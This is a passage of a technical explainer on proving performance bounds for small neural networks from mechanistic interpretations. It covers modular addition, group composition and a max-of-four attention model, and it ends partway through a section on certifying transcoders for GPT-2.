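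The main objection to grading explanations by their bounds is that a bound depends on the proof as well as the explanation. Someone who turns an informal account into a program must choose which details to use and where to make worst-case assumptions. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been stronger than necessary, and they still credit the account with real observations about the networks. The quadrature bound has the same weakness, since it fails for frequency 12 without splitting ReLU and succeeds with it, even though the split adds nothing to our understanding of the layer.

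Comparing two explanations by their bounds is fair only if both proofs reflect equal effort and skill. This is hard to check, especially when the people who proposed one explanation also write the verifier for the other.

The other difficulty is scale. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, but note that nobody knows how to obtain them for much larger networks. If every explanation of a large network leads to a vacuous bound, the bounds can't be used to rank the explanations. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has the same aim of using an understanding of a network to verify its behaviour. ARC, which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, looks for mathematical explanations that can be graded without a worst-case proof.

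## Terms the layer bound leaves out, and a network bounded in full

The bounds of 0.40 to 0.59 apply to a simplified version of the modular-addition layer. In that version, each neuron receives one pure cosine wave and outputs another, and only the |x|/2 half of ReLU is included. In an appendix on unfinished work, Yip and colleagues list the terms that a bound on the network's actual logits would also have to include.

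### The missing terms

- **The x/2 half of ReLU.** For pure waves its integral is zero, but the sum over a finite number of neurons isn't. By brute force, the sum reaches between 0.02 and 0.06 in the units of the |x| sum.
- **The weaker waves in each neuron.** In most neurons they account for less than 4% of the variance of the input and less than 2% of the variance of the outgoing weights.
- **The bias.** This is a constant that the layer adds to each neuron's input before the ReLU.
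- **A direct input from the embedding.** The ReLU also receives the embedding of the symbol at the position where the network gives its answer. The appendix takes this symbol to be the second number. According to the main text it is the equals sign, which would contribute the same amount for every pair.
- **The path around the layer.** In most of the trained networks it accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits.

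These small shares of variance can still matter to a worst-case bound, because the bound depends on a wave's height and variance grows with the square of the height. A weaker wave with 4% of the variance is a fifth as high as the main wave. If every neuron in a group had one, and a proof used nothing about their phases, the |x| sum could change by up to 2π × 0.2, or about 1.3. This exceeds the average integral of 0.85, so this term alone could make the bound vacuous.

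A proof therefore has to use whatever pattern the weaker waves have. The second-largest wave usually has twice the main frequency and a predictable phase. Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the third-largest wave only for neurons of frequency 12 whose third-largest wave has frequency 36. In those neurons, that wave's phase is about three times the main phase plus half a turn. They found no pattern in the fourth-largest waves.

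The formula could include some of what the bound leaves out. In another appendix, Yip and colleagues repeat the integral with a double-frequency wave and a constant added inside the ReLU, each the same size for every neuron in the group. The symmetry argument still works, and the result is still cos(k(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. They add that the correct answer scores highest whenever the neurons' activity is never negative, but this condition is too weak. For example, 1 − cos 2θ is never negative, yet its integral against cos 2θ is −π, which would give the correct answer the lowest score. The factor has to be positive, and a proof would have to confirm that for each difference a − b.

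The x/2 half and the path around the layer are easier because both are linear and each fits in a 59 × 59 table. Even if the program already has each neuron's 59 incoming and 59 outgoing values, filling in the table for the x/2 half takes 59 × 59 × 512 multiplications, or about 1.8 million, which is 13 times the linear target.

### Checking the description against the weights

The quadrature calculation takes little compute partly because it takes its list of frequencies, phases and widths as given. If the list describes neuron 17 as a wave of frequency 12 with phase 0.3, a program that confirms this directly has to compare the wave with the neuron's value for each of the 59 numbers, then do the same for its outgoing weights. The whole layer requires 60,416 comparisons, in addition to the multiplications needed to compute the values.

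Yip and colleagues want a description that a program can check in fewer steps than the number of neurons times the modulus. They expect it to contain the key frequencies, the grouping and order of the neurons, and each neuron's width and phase. They also expect it to give the planes in which the embedding and the final matrix place each frequency's circle, and the rotations and scalings that attention applies to those circles.

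Most of the reduction in computation would come from using the planes. If the embedding puts the 59 numbers on four circles, eight directions (two for each circle) determine every neuron's input. A program could then multiply the first matrix by eight vectors instead of 59, which takes about 0.5 million multiplications instead of 3.9 million. The reduction would grow with the modulus, as long as the network still used only a few frequencies. Yip and colleagues call this task relatively straightforward given their interpretation, but they left it as future work.

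### What has been proved about the trained layer

For each key frequency, the theorem is that

|Σᵢ Δᵢ |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)| cos(kc + ψᵢ) − (4/3) cos(k(a+b−c))| ≤ ε

for every a, b and c. The sum runs over the neurons of that frequency, and ε is the folded total for that frequency. The widths Δ and the phases φ and ψ come from the trained weights. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a program that uses the correct version of the rectangle formula.

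The theorem covers only four sums built from the dominant waves in the weights. No proven bound covers the other terms, so the theorem doesn't limit how far the layer's real output can be from the pizza formula. It also doesn't guarantee that the network adds any particular pair correctly, and the evidence for that still comes from the brute-force check.

Later summaries can make this result sound stronger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which applies the same approach to learned features, groups the work on modular addition with the work on other group operations and credits both with non-vacuous proofs for models that solve more interesting tasks. This is generous for modular addition, since the non-vacuous bound covers one part of one layer and not the model's performance.

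### A plan for the remainder

To complete the bound, Yip and colleagues propose to write every matrix in the network as its idealised version plus a remainder. For the layer alone, let W be the outgoing weights and u the inputs to the ReLU, with W = W̃ + N and u = ũ + ε, where the tilde marks the idealised version. Then

W · ReLU(u) = W̃ · ReLU(ũ) + W̃ · [ReLU(ũ + ε) − ReLU(ũ)] + N · ReLU(u).

The quadrature bound covers the |x|/2 half of the first term on the right. The second term is the effect of wrong inputs on idealised outgoing weights, and the third is the effect of wrong outgoing weights.

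In the second term, the remainder ε sits inside the ReLU. Yip and colleagues write |x + ε| as |x| + (|x + ε| − |x|), where the bracketed difference is never larger in magnitude than ε. If x is 3 and ε is −0.5, the absolute value falls by 0.5. If x is 0.2 and ε is the same, it rises by only 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3. Taking an absolute value therefore never magnifies a remainder, but multiplying by a matrix can, and remainders compound when a network multiplies several matrices in a row.

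Yip and colleagues would then ask how tight a worst-case bound one can prove on these terms with a given amount of computation, and how large the terms are when measured. If the measured terms were small but the proven bounds were large, the problem would lie in the proof technique. Large measured terms would mean that the interpretation had missed something.

In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues used much the same method to bound a simpler kind of network in full. This kind of network has no attention and no path around the layer, so fewer terms need a bound.

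### Groups and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must change nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 59 form a group under addition. The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters in this second group. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

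A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For example, three objects can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each rearrangement of the objects is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't break down into representations on smaller spaces. In modular addition, the irreducible representations are the rotations at each Fourier frequency, as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) notes before turning to arbitrary finite groups.

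The triangle's matrices move every point of the plane, but they always send corners to corners. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors like these three corners a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation. For five objects, the simplest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Such sets can be read off trained weights. For example, the weights of one network that had learned to combine rearrangements of four objects contained a tetrahedron.

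### One neuron for each pair of corners

The networks receive two rearrangements, x and y, and score every possible answer z:

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ wᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

The correct answer is the combination xy. For five objects there are 120 possible answers, 14,400 input pairs and 128 neurons.

According to Wu and colleagues, each neuron belongs to one representation and to an ordered pair of corners, b and b′. Up to scaling, its weights are

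l(x) = b·ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′, w(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′,

where a is a vector shared by the whole group of neurons. Every pair of corners has at least one neuron.

The pairs are what make the calculation work. The input x acts on the corner b and turns it into another corner, and y does the same to b′. Since the sum runs over all pairs, moving the corners around only changes the order of the terms. Relabelling the corners gives

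−Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[a·(b − b′)],

summed over all pairs. The inputs and the answer now appear only as x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how far z is from the correct answer and equals the identity exactly when z = xy.

With three objects one can work out the scores by hand. Call the discrepancy w, and write α(j) for a·bⱼ. With corners of a suitable length, the sum becomes a constant minus the total of ReLU[α(w(j)) − α(j)] over the three objects. For α values of 1, 0 and −1, the scores are:

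| Discrepancy between z and the correct answer | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.33 |
| Swap of objects 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Swap of objects 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Swap of objects 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Either cycle of all three | 2 | −0.67 |

The correct answer leads by 1, which is the smallest gap between two α values. If two of the values were equal, a wrong answer that swapped those two objects would tie with the correct one. Wu and colleagues prove that for this type of representation no answer beats the correct one, whatever a is, but a tie is still possible, so a verifier has to calculate the lead from the weights.

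In the modular-addition layer, the inputs shift the neurons' phases, usually to points between the phases of other neurons. This changes the sum slightly, so the proof has to allow for quadrature error. In the group networks, every corner lands exactly on another corner, so the idealised sum has no such error. The x/2 half of ReLU also cancels exactly, because the corners add up to zero.

Rearrangements also have a one-dimensional representation, the sign, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The networks handle the sign with a shortcut, using two kinds of neuron and the bias to compute sign(z) · (1 − |sign(x) − sign(y)|), which is the product of the three signs.

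The interpretation also explains why networks trained on five objects learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which was a puzzle in earlier work. The first representation has a set of five vectors and needs 25 of the 128 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest set for the other has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons.

### The verifier

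The verifier of Wu and colleagues receives the trained weights and a label for each neuron, consisting of its representation, its corners, the shared vector and a strength. It then works as follows:

1. Check that the matrices really permute the listed corners, that the shared vector is the same throughout each group of neurons, and that the strengths are equal for all pairs of corners. (The sign neurons have a similar test of their own.)
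2. Build the idealised network from the labels.
3. Calculate the idealised margin M, the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit.
4. For each input pair, calculate a limit L(x, y) on how much of that margin the real network could lose.
5. Count the pairs for which M is larger than L(x, y). Their share of all pairs is the proven accuracy.

Done naively, steps 3 and 4 would be as slow as brute force. Running the network on one pair takes time proportional to m|G|, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the size of the group. There are |G|² pairs, so the total time grows as m|G|³, which comes to about 221 million multiplications for five objects.

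Symmetry removes nearly all the computation in step 3. The idealised logits depend only on the discrepancy, so every input pair gives the same scores in a different order and has the same margin. Step 3 therefore needs only one pair, and the time falls to m|G|.

Step 4 does need a calculation for every pair, but it avoids computing all 120 logits. The limit L(x, y) is the sum of four parts:

- the greatest length of any answer's list of outgoing remainders, times the length of the list of real neuron activities
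- the greatest length of any answer's list of idealised outgoing weights, times the length of the list of differences between real and idealised activities
- the largest difference between the real and idealised bias
- the idealised logit of the correct answer minus its real logit

The first two parts correspond to the two remainder terms in the plan of Yip and colleagues. They are valid because multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results never gives more than the product of the lists' lengths. For example, if the outgoing remainders for every answer have a length of at most 0.05 and the activities have a length of 20, the first part is at most 1. The lengths of the weight lists are the same for every input, so each pair needs only the two activity lengths and one logit. The total number of steps is a small constant times m|G|², which is about 1.8 million.

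This comparison accounts for the whole network and again leaves out only rounding. A weight that doesn't fit the interpretation adds to one of the remainders, and the bias has its own term.

They also give a looser version of the distance limit that measures the contributions of x and y separately. Computing it takes m|G| steps, which is proportional to the number of weights. The results below are for the tighter, slower version.

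### What the verifier certified

The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks trained on five objects, in about a third of the time brute force takes.

In the time the verifier takes, a program that ran the network on each pair could cover about 34% of the pairs, and so would prove an accuracy of at most 34%. The verifier's average bound of 50.4% is higher, and some of its bounds are near 100%. For networks where its bound is 0%, partial brute force does better.

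The earlier interpretations gave no useful bound. In one, each neuron's weights combine the entries of a single irreducible representation, but the ReLU step remains a black box, so the interpretation doesn't determine what the neurons compute together. The other is the coset account, in which a typical set consists of all the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 2. Many different networks fit this description, including ones where a neuron is nearly inactive on inputs that should activate it. The account also omits the bias, which turned out to be large. Wu and colleagues trained further networks without a bias to give this account a better chance, but the bounds were still vacuous.

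Both accounts describe real properties of a neuron's weights. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's list of weights has both properties exactly when it has the form their own interpretation gives it. The earlier accounts left out the relation between neurons that the proof depends on, namely the shared vector and the complete set of pairs.

*Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, a Fields Institute talk abstract, offers a rival unification in which the algorithms in the seemingly conflicting descriptions all implement an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. A verifier built on that account could be compared directly with the verifier discussed here, especially on the networks that the latter can't certify.

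The guarantee covers which answer the network ranks first, but only weakly constrains how confident the network is in that answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a correct answer that is only slightly ahead. If the proven margin is M, the loss on that pair is at most log(1 + 119e⁻ᴹ). For a margin just above zero, this bound is 4.79, the loss of a network that gives all 120 answers equal scores. A margin of 5 lowers the bound to 0.59. Wu and colleagues tried this and one other way of bounding the loss, and neither gave a meaningful result.

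### Why the other networks fail

When the vector a differs between neurons, relabelling the corners no longer removes x and y from the formula, because a changes with each relabelled pair. The margin then varies with the input, so the margin for one pair doesn't hold for all the others. An interpretation that listed one shared vector would pass the first check, but its idealised weights would be far from the real ones, and the distance limit would exceed the margin. These networks also have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training stopped at a poor solution.

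If neurons for some pairs of corners are missing, relabelling moves the gaps to different places for different inputs, so the sum again depends on more than the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum. A proof would need an error bound like the one for quadrature, but for a double sum.

Of the 100 networks, 45 have one of the two defects. The share is higher for networks trained on two other groups, at 48% for the rearrangements of four objects and 78% for the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Missing pairs are typical when the sets of corners are large compared with the group. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the group of all rearrangements of five objects suits their method especially well. They got some non-vacuous bounds for the other two groups, but they have only preliminary observations for groups whose representations need complex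 numbers.

The method partly explains the all-or-nothing pattern of the results. The idealised margin is one number for the whole network, so if the distance limit varies little between pairs, nearly all pairs pass or nearly all fail. An interpretation that is only slightly too inaccurate can therefore give a bound of 0%.

### A threefold saving

One fair objection is that this verifier saves no time. Training took 25,000 passes over 5,760 examples, and the brute-force check takes less computation than three more such passes. The verifier's running time also excludes the search for the interpretation. A program does this search automatically, but its step for sorting the neurons' vectors into clusters is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the interpretation with the best bound. Three runs of the verifier take longer than brute force, even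 without counting the search.

Conventionally, only the final proof counts, which is reasonable if the purpose is to test the interpretation. The verifier can calculate the margin from one input pair only because the network has the symmetry that the interpretation describes. For the 45 certified networks, this is strong evidence that the description is nearly complete. The objection is much stronger against the idea that such proofs are already a practical way to certify networks.

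The verifier's advantage over brute force would grow with the size of the group, since brute force takes |G| times as many steps, apart from constant factors. But the verifier still goes through every input pair. Ten objects have about 3.6 million rearrangements, which make 13 trillion pairs, too many for this version to be practical. A proof for a group of that size would have to use the looser distance limit, which doesn't require going through the pairs, or something like it.

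## Trading tightness against cost in proofs about an attention layer

The verifier of Wu and colleagues is one compromise between how much computation a proof takes and how tight its bound is. Gross and colleagues compared many more. They wrote 102 proof programs for one kind of network, ran each on 151 trained copies, and recorded how much accuracy each program certified and how many operations it took. The layer they studied is an attention layer, which has no ReLU.

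### A network that picks the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has 8,320 weights. Each copy trained on 384,000 random sequences, about 2% of the 16.8 million possible. On average, the copies got 99.92% of all sequences right.

The layer attends to larger numbers and copies them. It gives each of the four numbers a score, then uses an exponential function called softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A number that is larger by 1 scores about 1.24 higher, which makes its weight 3.4 times as large. In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, the number 40 gets nearly 98% of the weight and 37 gets most of the rest. Each number mainly raises its own logit, so the network answers 40. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01%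 of sequences.

Everything apart from softmax is linear, so the weights can be multiplied out into five tables:

- The attention table gives the score of each number, depending on which number comes last in the sequence.
- The copying table shows how much each number raises each logit when the layer attends to it.
- The direct table shows how much the last number raises each logit through the path around the layer.
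- Two small tables hold the effects of a number's position, one on the scores and one on the logits.

Position hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on the scores, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

### Brute force and the cubic proof

The paper's estimate for running the network on every sequence is about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. That seems high, because it implies eight million operations per sequence for a network with 8,320 weights. A direct count gives roughly 2⁴⁰. By either count, the next proof takes far fewer operations, about 2²⁵ (34 million), and it certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. Brute force could cover at most a few hundred sequences with that many operations.

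The proof that needs less computation is called cubic because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. It checks only "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number, and copies of at most one other number. To cover the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, it checks 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. If the network gets both right, it must also get the original sequence right.

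This works because softmax produces a weighted average. Consider how far one wrong answer is ahead of the correct one. Suppose that 50 and 20 together have a weight of 10 (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1) and contribute −6 per unit of weight. Let 10 have a weight of 1 and contribute 20, and let 30 have a weight of 2 and contribute 10. The wrong answer's lead is then:

| Sequence | Calculation | Lead of the wrong answer |
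|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 50, 20 | (−60 + 20 + 20) / 12 | −1.67 |
| 10, 30, 50, 20 | (−60 + 20 + 20) / 13 | −1.54 |
| 30, 30, 50, 20 | (−60 + 20 + 20) / 14 | −1.43 |

The mixed result is a weighted average of the two pure results, so it always lies between them. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. The simpler approach of putting all the weight on the worst number would give a useless bound of 0%, because a network that ignored the largest number would always be wrong.

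The program checks about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences, because a few checks can certify many sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the two remaining places hold numbers smaller than 50. There are 50 candidates for those places, and the program checks each one by putting copies of it in both. If 45 candidates pass, then every mixture of those 45 is also correct. The 50 can be in any of three positions, so this certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences.

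The same example shows how the bound loses accuracy. Five of the 50 candidates (10%) fail, but the program counts 1,425 of the 7,500 sequences (19%) as failures. It also assumes the numbers are in the worst order, and it treats the logits as if all of the layer's attention were on the worst position.

The cubic proof's advantage grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to pick the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic proof certified 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, they estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. (Gross compared it to training GPT-4 when he spoke to Filan, which is a vast understatement by this estimate.)

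### Proofs below cubic cost

The other 100 programs do not go through all combinations of three numbers. Each uses one of ten ways to bound errors in the attention table, one of five ways to handle the direct table, and one of two ways to add the parts together.

All of these proofs use the fact that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. In the mainline network, a correct answer usually leads by at least 7 when the layer attends only to the largest number. Any other number can push a wrong answer ahead by about 43 if it gets as much weight as the largest. But a number 1 below the largest gets only about a third of that weight, so its effect is about 13. The effect drops to about 1.1 for a number 3 below the largest and about 0.3 for a number 4 below.

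The exact value of a smaller number matters only if it is close to the largest. The programs use a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as one group. If the network would be right even with the worst member of the group, the programs count every sequence made from the group as correct. They count sequences with a smaller number inside the gap as wrong, which alone excludes about 6.9% of all sequences from the proven accuracy.

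A straightforward search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but the proof only has to list the gaps and confirm that they work.

### Subtracting a mean

A program that runs in less than cubic time has to take worst cases separately for quantities that depend on each other. For example, a wrong answer's lead is the sum of a direct part, which depends on the last number and the answer, and a copying part, which depends on the largest number and the answer. Computing every sum requires going through 64³ combinations. Maximizing each part separately requires only 64² per part, but the two maxima may belong to different answers.

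Take two wrong answers, A and B, with two possible last numbers and two possible largest numbers:

| Part of the lead | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, first choice of last number | 10 | 0 |
| Direct, second choice of last number | 11 | 1 |
| Copying, first choice of largest number | −13 | −3 |
| Copying, second choice of largest number | −12 | −2 |

The largest real total is −1 for both answers, so the correct answer always wins. The proof fails because it adds the separate maxima, 11 from the direct part of A and −2 from the copying part of B, to get 9.

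We can fix this by averaging the direct part over the last number, which gives 10.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and moving these averages into the copying part. The largest copying value is then −1.5 for either answer, and the rest of the direct part is at most 0.5. The bound is therefore −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, which is exact here.

Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". The bound is valid for any numbers, but it is tight only if the part being averaged varies little in the direction of the average. They use their interpretation of the network to find where this holds. The direct table mostly favours larger answers regardless of the last number. Without the trick, the average bound of the best sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

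The trick matters less for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, leaving it out lowers the bound only from 56.1% to 48.6%.

### Bounding differences within a row

A proof can also save compute by not multiplying out the attention table, which is a product of four matrices. Any table can be split into simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. In the attention table, the strongest pattern has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next has one of about 13. The strongest pattern gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of which number comes last. A program can compute this pattern exactly with little compute, and then it only has to bound the rest.

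A proof only needs to bound the differences between scores within a row, because adding the same amount to every score in the row leaves the softmax weights, and therefore the output, unchanged.

For a product of two matrices, these differences can be bounded using the range of each row of the second matrix, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. The bound is the sum of these ranges, each multiplied by the size of the matching entry in the first matrix. For example, if the first matrix has the single row (2, −1) and the second has the rows (3, 5, 4) and (10, 12, 11), both ranges are 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. The actual product is (−4, −2, −3), whose largest difference is 2. A cruder method that used only the sizes of the entries would limit the size of each entry of the product to 22, and so the difference to 44.

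For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, this "max row-diff trick" needs one pass through each matrix, or 4,096 entries in all, while computing the product takes 131,072 multiplications. The trick can also be applied repeatedly to a longer chain of matrices, with one pass through each.

### The measured trade-off

The main results for four numbers are averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows the bound without mean subtraction. Where the program approximates a table, the column instead shows the bound after replacing the row-difference method with a limit based only on singular values.

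| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | |
| Sub-cubic, tables multiplied out | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 34.9% |
| Attention table approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct table approximated | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 0.0003% |
| Attention error bounded in linear time | 2²¹ | 31.6% | |
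| Same, with direct table approximated | 2²¹ | 28.3% | |

A bound of 0.0003% is about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences of four equal numbers, which the program checks without the approximation. There are 64 such sequences, and the network's copying fails for about seven of them.

The cubic proof takes much less computation than brute force and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the bound by another 25 points. After that, the bounds keep falling while the estimated number of operations hardly changes. The later methods have lower growth rates, but with a vocabulary of only 64, the operations they save are few compared with those that remain. For this network alone, there is no reason to choose the proof that certifies 28.3% over the one that certifies 70.2%.

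Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying table without multiplying it out. The computation therefore grows linearly with the number of weights only for the attention and direct parts, and not for any of their useful proofs as a whole. They link this failure to a gap in their interpretation, which identifies the table as copying but doesn't explain how a product of narrow matrices can copy.

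The bounds also show that the last number has little influence through the direct path, since replacing every row of the direct table with the average row barely changes the bound. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To compare how much understanding different proofs use, Gross and colleagues define "unexplained dimensionality" as the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. For example, an unknown function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 inputs counts as 128.

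Brute force treats the network as an unknown function from 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits, which has 64⁵ values, or about a billion. The cubic proof uses the division into five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 4 × 64, for a total of 12,800 values. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 4,000 to 8,000 values unexplained.

Proofs that leave fewer values unexplained tend to be shorter, which fits the claim that short proofs need understanding. But most of the difference is between brute force and the other proofs. The number of unexplained values hardly differs among the sub-cubic proofs, although their bounds range from 28% to 70%. This measure also takes the proof's structural assumptions as given, so it can't show how accurate they are.

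Overall, proofs that use more understanding of the network have worse bounds. The slides for a later talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), present this as a puzzle. Gross and colleagues' explanation is that researchers use more understanding to shorten proofs, and a shorter description of a network usually loses some detail. Among proofs of similar length, a better interpretation should give a better bound.

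Comparing networks tests whether a more faithful interpretation gives tighter bounds. The interpretation treats the attention table as a single pattern, so it should be more faithful in networks where the strongest pattern dominates more. The ratio of the two largest singular values measures this dominance, and it averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. For several kinds of proof, networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds for the same amount of computation.

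The effect is modest. In the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio explains 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41), and increasing the ratio by one standard deviation raises the bound by less than three percentage points. For longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. Part of the relation comes from how this proof is constructed. It bounds the attention error using the largest singular value of what remains after the main pattern is removed, which is close to the second singular value in the ratio. The result confirms that this kind of proof is sensitive to errors in the interpretation, but it is weak evidence that tightness can rank interpretations in general.

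### Errors that compound

The fall from about 60% to about 30% at the bottom of the table comes mainly from bounding the attention table in linear time, which rules out multiplying the four matrices together. The program instead removes the strongest patterns from each matrix, leaving remainders that look like random noise. It then has to bound the differences within a row of the product of the four remainders.

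In the mainline network, the largest such difference is 1.85. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound it:

| Method | Bound on the row difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out, then double the largest entry | about 2 |
| Multiply out some of them, then use row differences | 5.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Use row differences at every step, in linear time | 97 |
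| Multiply the root sums of squares, in linear time | 2,732 |

The useful bound that requires the least computation is therefore 52 times the true value. In the same units, a number's score rises by about 7 for each step in size, so the true error equals about a quarter of a step. An error as large as the bound, 97, would equal nearly 14 steps. This bound therefore doesn't rule out that the network attends more to 36 than to 49. It guarantees that the network attends most to the largest number only if that number exceeds the others by at least 14, which is true of roughly two-fifths of all sequences. That is close to the 31.6% that the proof certifies.

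The bound grows because each multiplication adds up 32 products, and the method assumes that they all have the same sign. The sum of 32 terms of size 1 is typically about √32, or 5.7, if their signs are random, but it is 32 if the signs all agree. Each of the three multiplications can therefore loosen the bound by a factor of about 5.7, which would make a factor of about 180 in all. The actual factor is lower, partly because 1.85 is already the worst case over all the rows.

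Gross and colleagues call these remainders structureless, meaning that they found no pattern a proof could use, but the remainders are not perfectly random. When the team replaced the entries with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest row difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so a proof that assumed random remainders would have understated the error. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a larger maximum tends to be further ahead of the other numbers in the sequence, so noise does less harm.

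The problem is worse in deeper networks because each layer adds more matrices to the chain. The Topos Institute slides list exponential growth with depth as an open problem.

### Why random-looking remainders resist short proofs

The cancellation in a product of noisy matrices depends on all of their entries together. Multiplying the matrices out reveals it, but the proof is meant to avoid that computation. A shorter argument would need a reason for the cancellation, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists.

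Gross gave Filan a simpler example. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. Guaranteeing this for a given collection requires checking every pair, which means 499,500 checks for 1,000 vectors, and a much faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If someone instead chose the vectors by a systematic rule, the rule could limit how much any two overlap.

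Gross's proposed fine-tuning can suppress only noise that serves no function anywhere in the network. Other noise is a side effect of parts that are useful elsewhere, so removing it would damage the network. For this noise, he expects to need a systematic arrangement like the one for the vectors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case.

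Gross told Filan in 2025 that, in theory, he had not yet met anything that looked like "a fundamental total obstacle" to proofs about larger networks. The measurements on this small network are consistent with this, since the true error in the attention table is harmless and the proof overestimates it. But his remedies require changing the network before proving anything about it, so they are less useful to someone who needs a guarantee about a network exactly as it was trained.

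## Certifying learned interpretations of larger networks

Yip and colleagues could bound their layer because they had a formula for it. Nobody has such a formula for a whole layer of a language model. Researchers instead train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model, or pick out the parts that seem to matter for some behaviour. The usual tools are:

- **Sparse autoencoders**, which copy the numbers passing between two layers but have to write them as a combination of a few "features" from a long list.
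- **Transcoders**, which receive the same input as an MLP layer and imitate its output, also through a few active features.
- **Crosscoders**, which describe the activity of all the layers at once with a single list of features.
- **Circuits**, which are subsets of the network's own components that researchers take to be responsible for some behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that sparse autoencoders were working on networks with billions of parameters by mid-2024. To label a feature, researchers usually have another language model summarise the texts that activate it. The labels are informative about the original network only if the learned description matches it. Most tests of that match report the error on ordinary text and don't bound the worst case.

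### A worst-case bound for a replacement layer

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the worst case for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two kinds of replacement layer. Its main example is GPT-2, a small 12-layer language model from 2019. GPT-2 represents each word as a list of 768 numbers, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Its replacement layers have 24,576 features.

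A transcoder T is "δ-equivalent" to an MLP layer on a set H of inputs if

|MLP(h)ⱼ − T(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for every h in H and every output coordinate j.

This bound has the same form as the one for modular addition, except that a trained network replaces the formula F and the set H replaces the set of all possible inputs. For a sparse autoencoder, h replaces MLP(h), because an autoencoder is supposed to return its input. Its certificate therefore covers how well the features represent the model's activity, but not what any layer computes.

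Ladner and Althoff build H from synonyms:

1. Take a sentence from a collection of Wikipedia text and choose a word in it with many meanings.
2. Replace words before the chosen word with synonyms. (Later words can't affect GPT-2's activity at that position.) The mildest setting replaces one word, and the strongest has a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Run GPT-2 on each version and record the 768 numbers at the chosen word, at the layer in question.
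4. Find the lowest and highest recorded value of each number. H is the box that contains every combination of values within these ranges.

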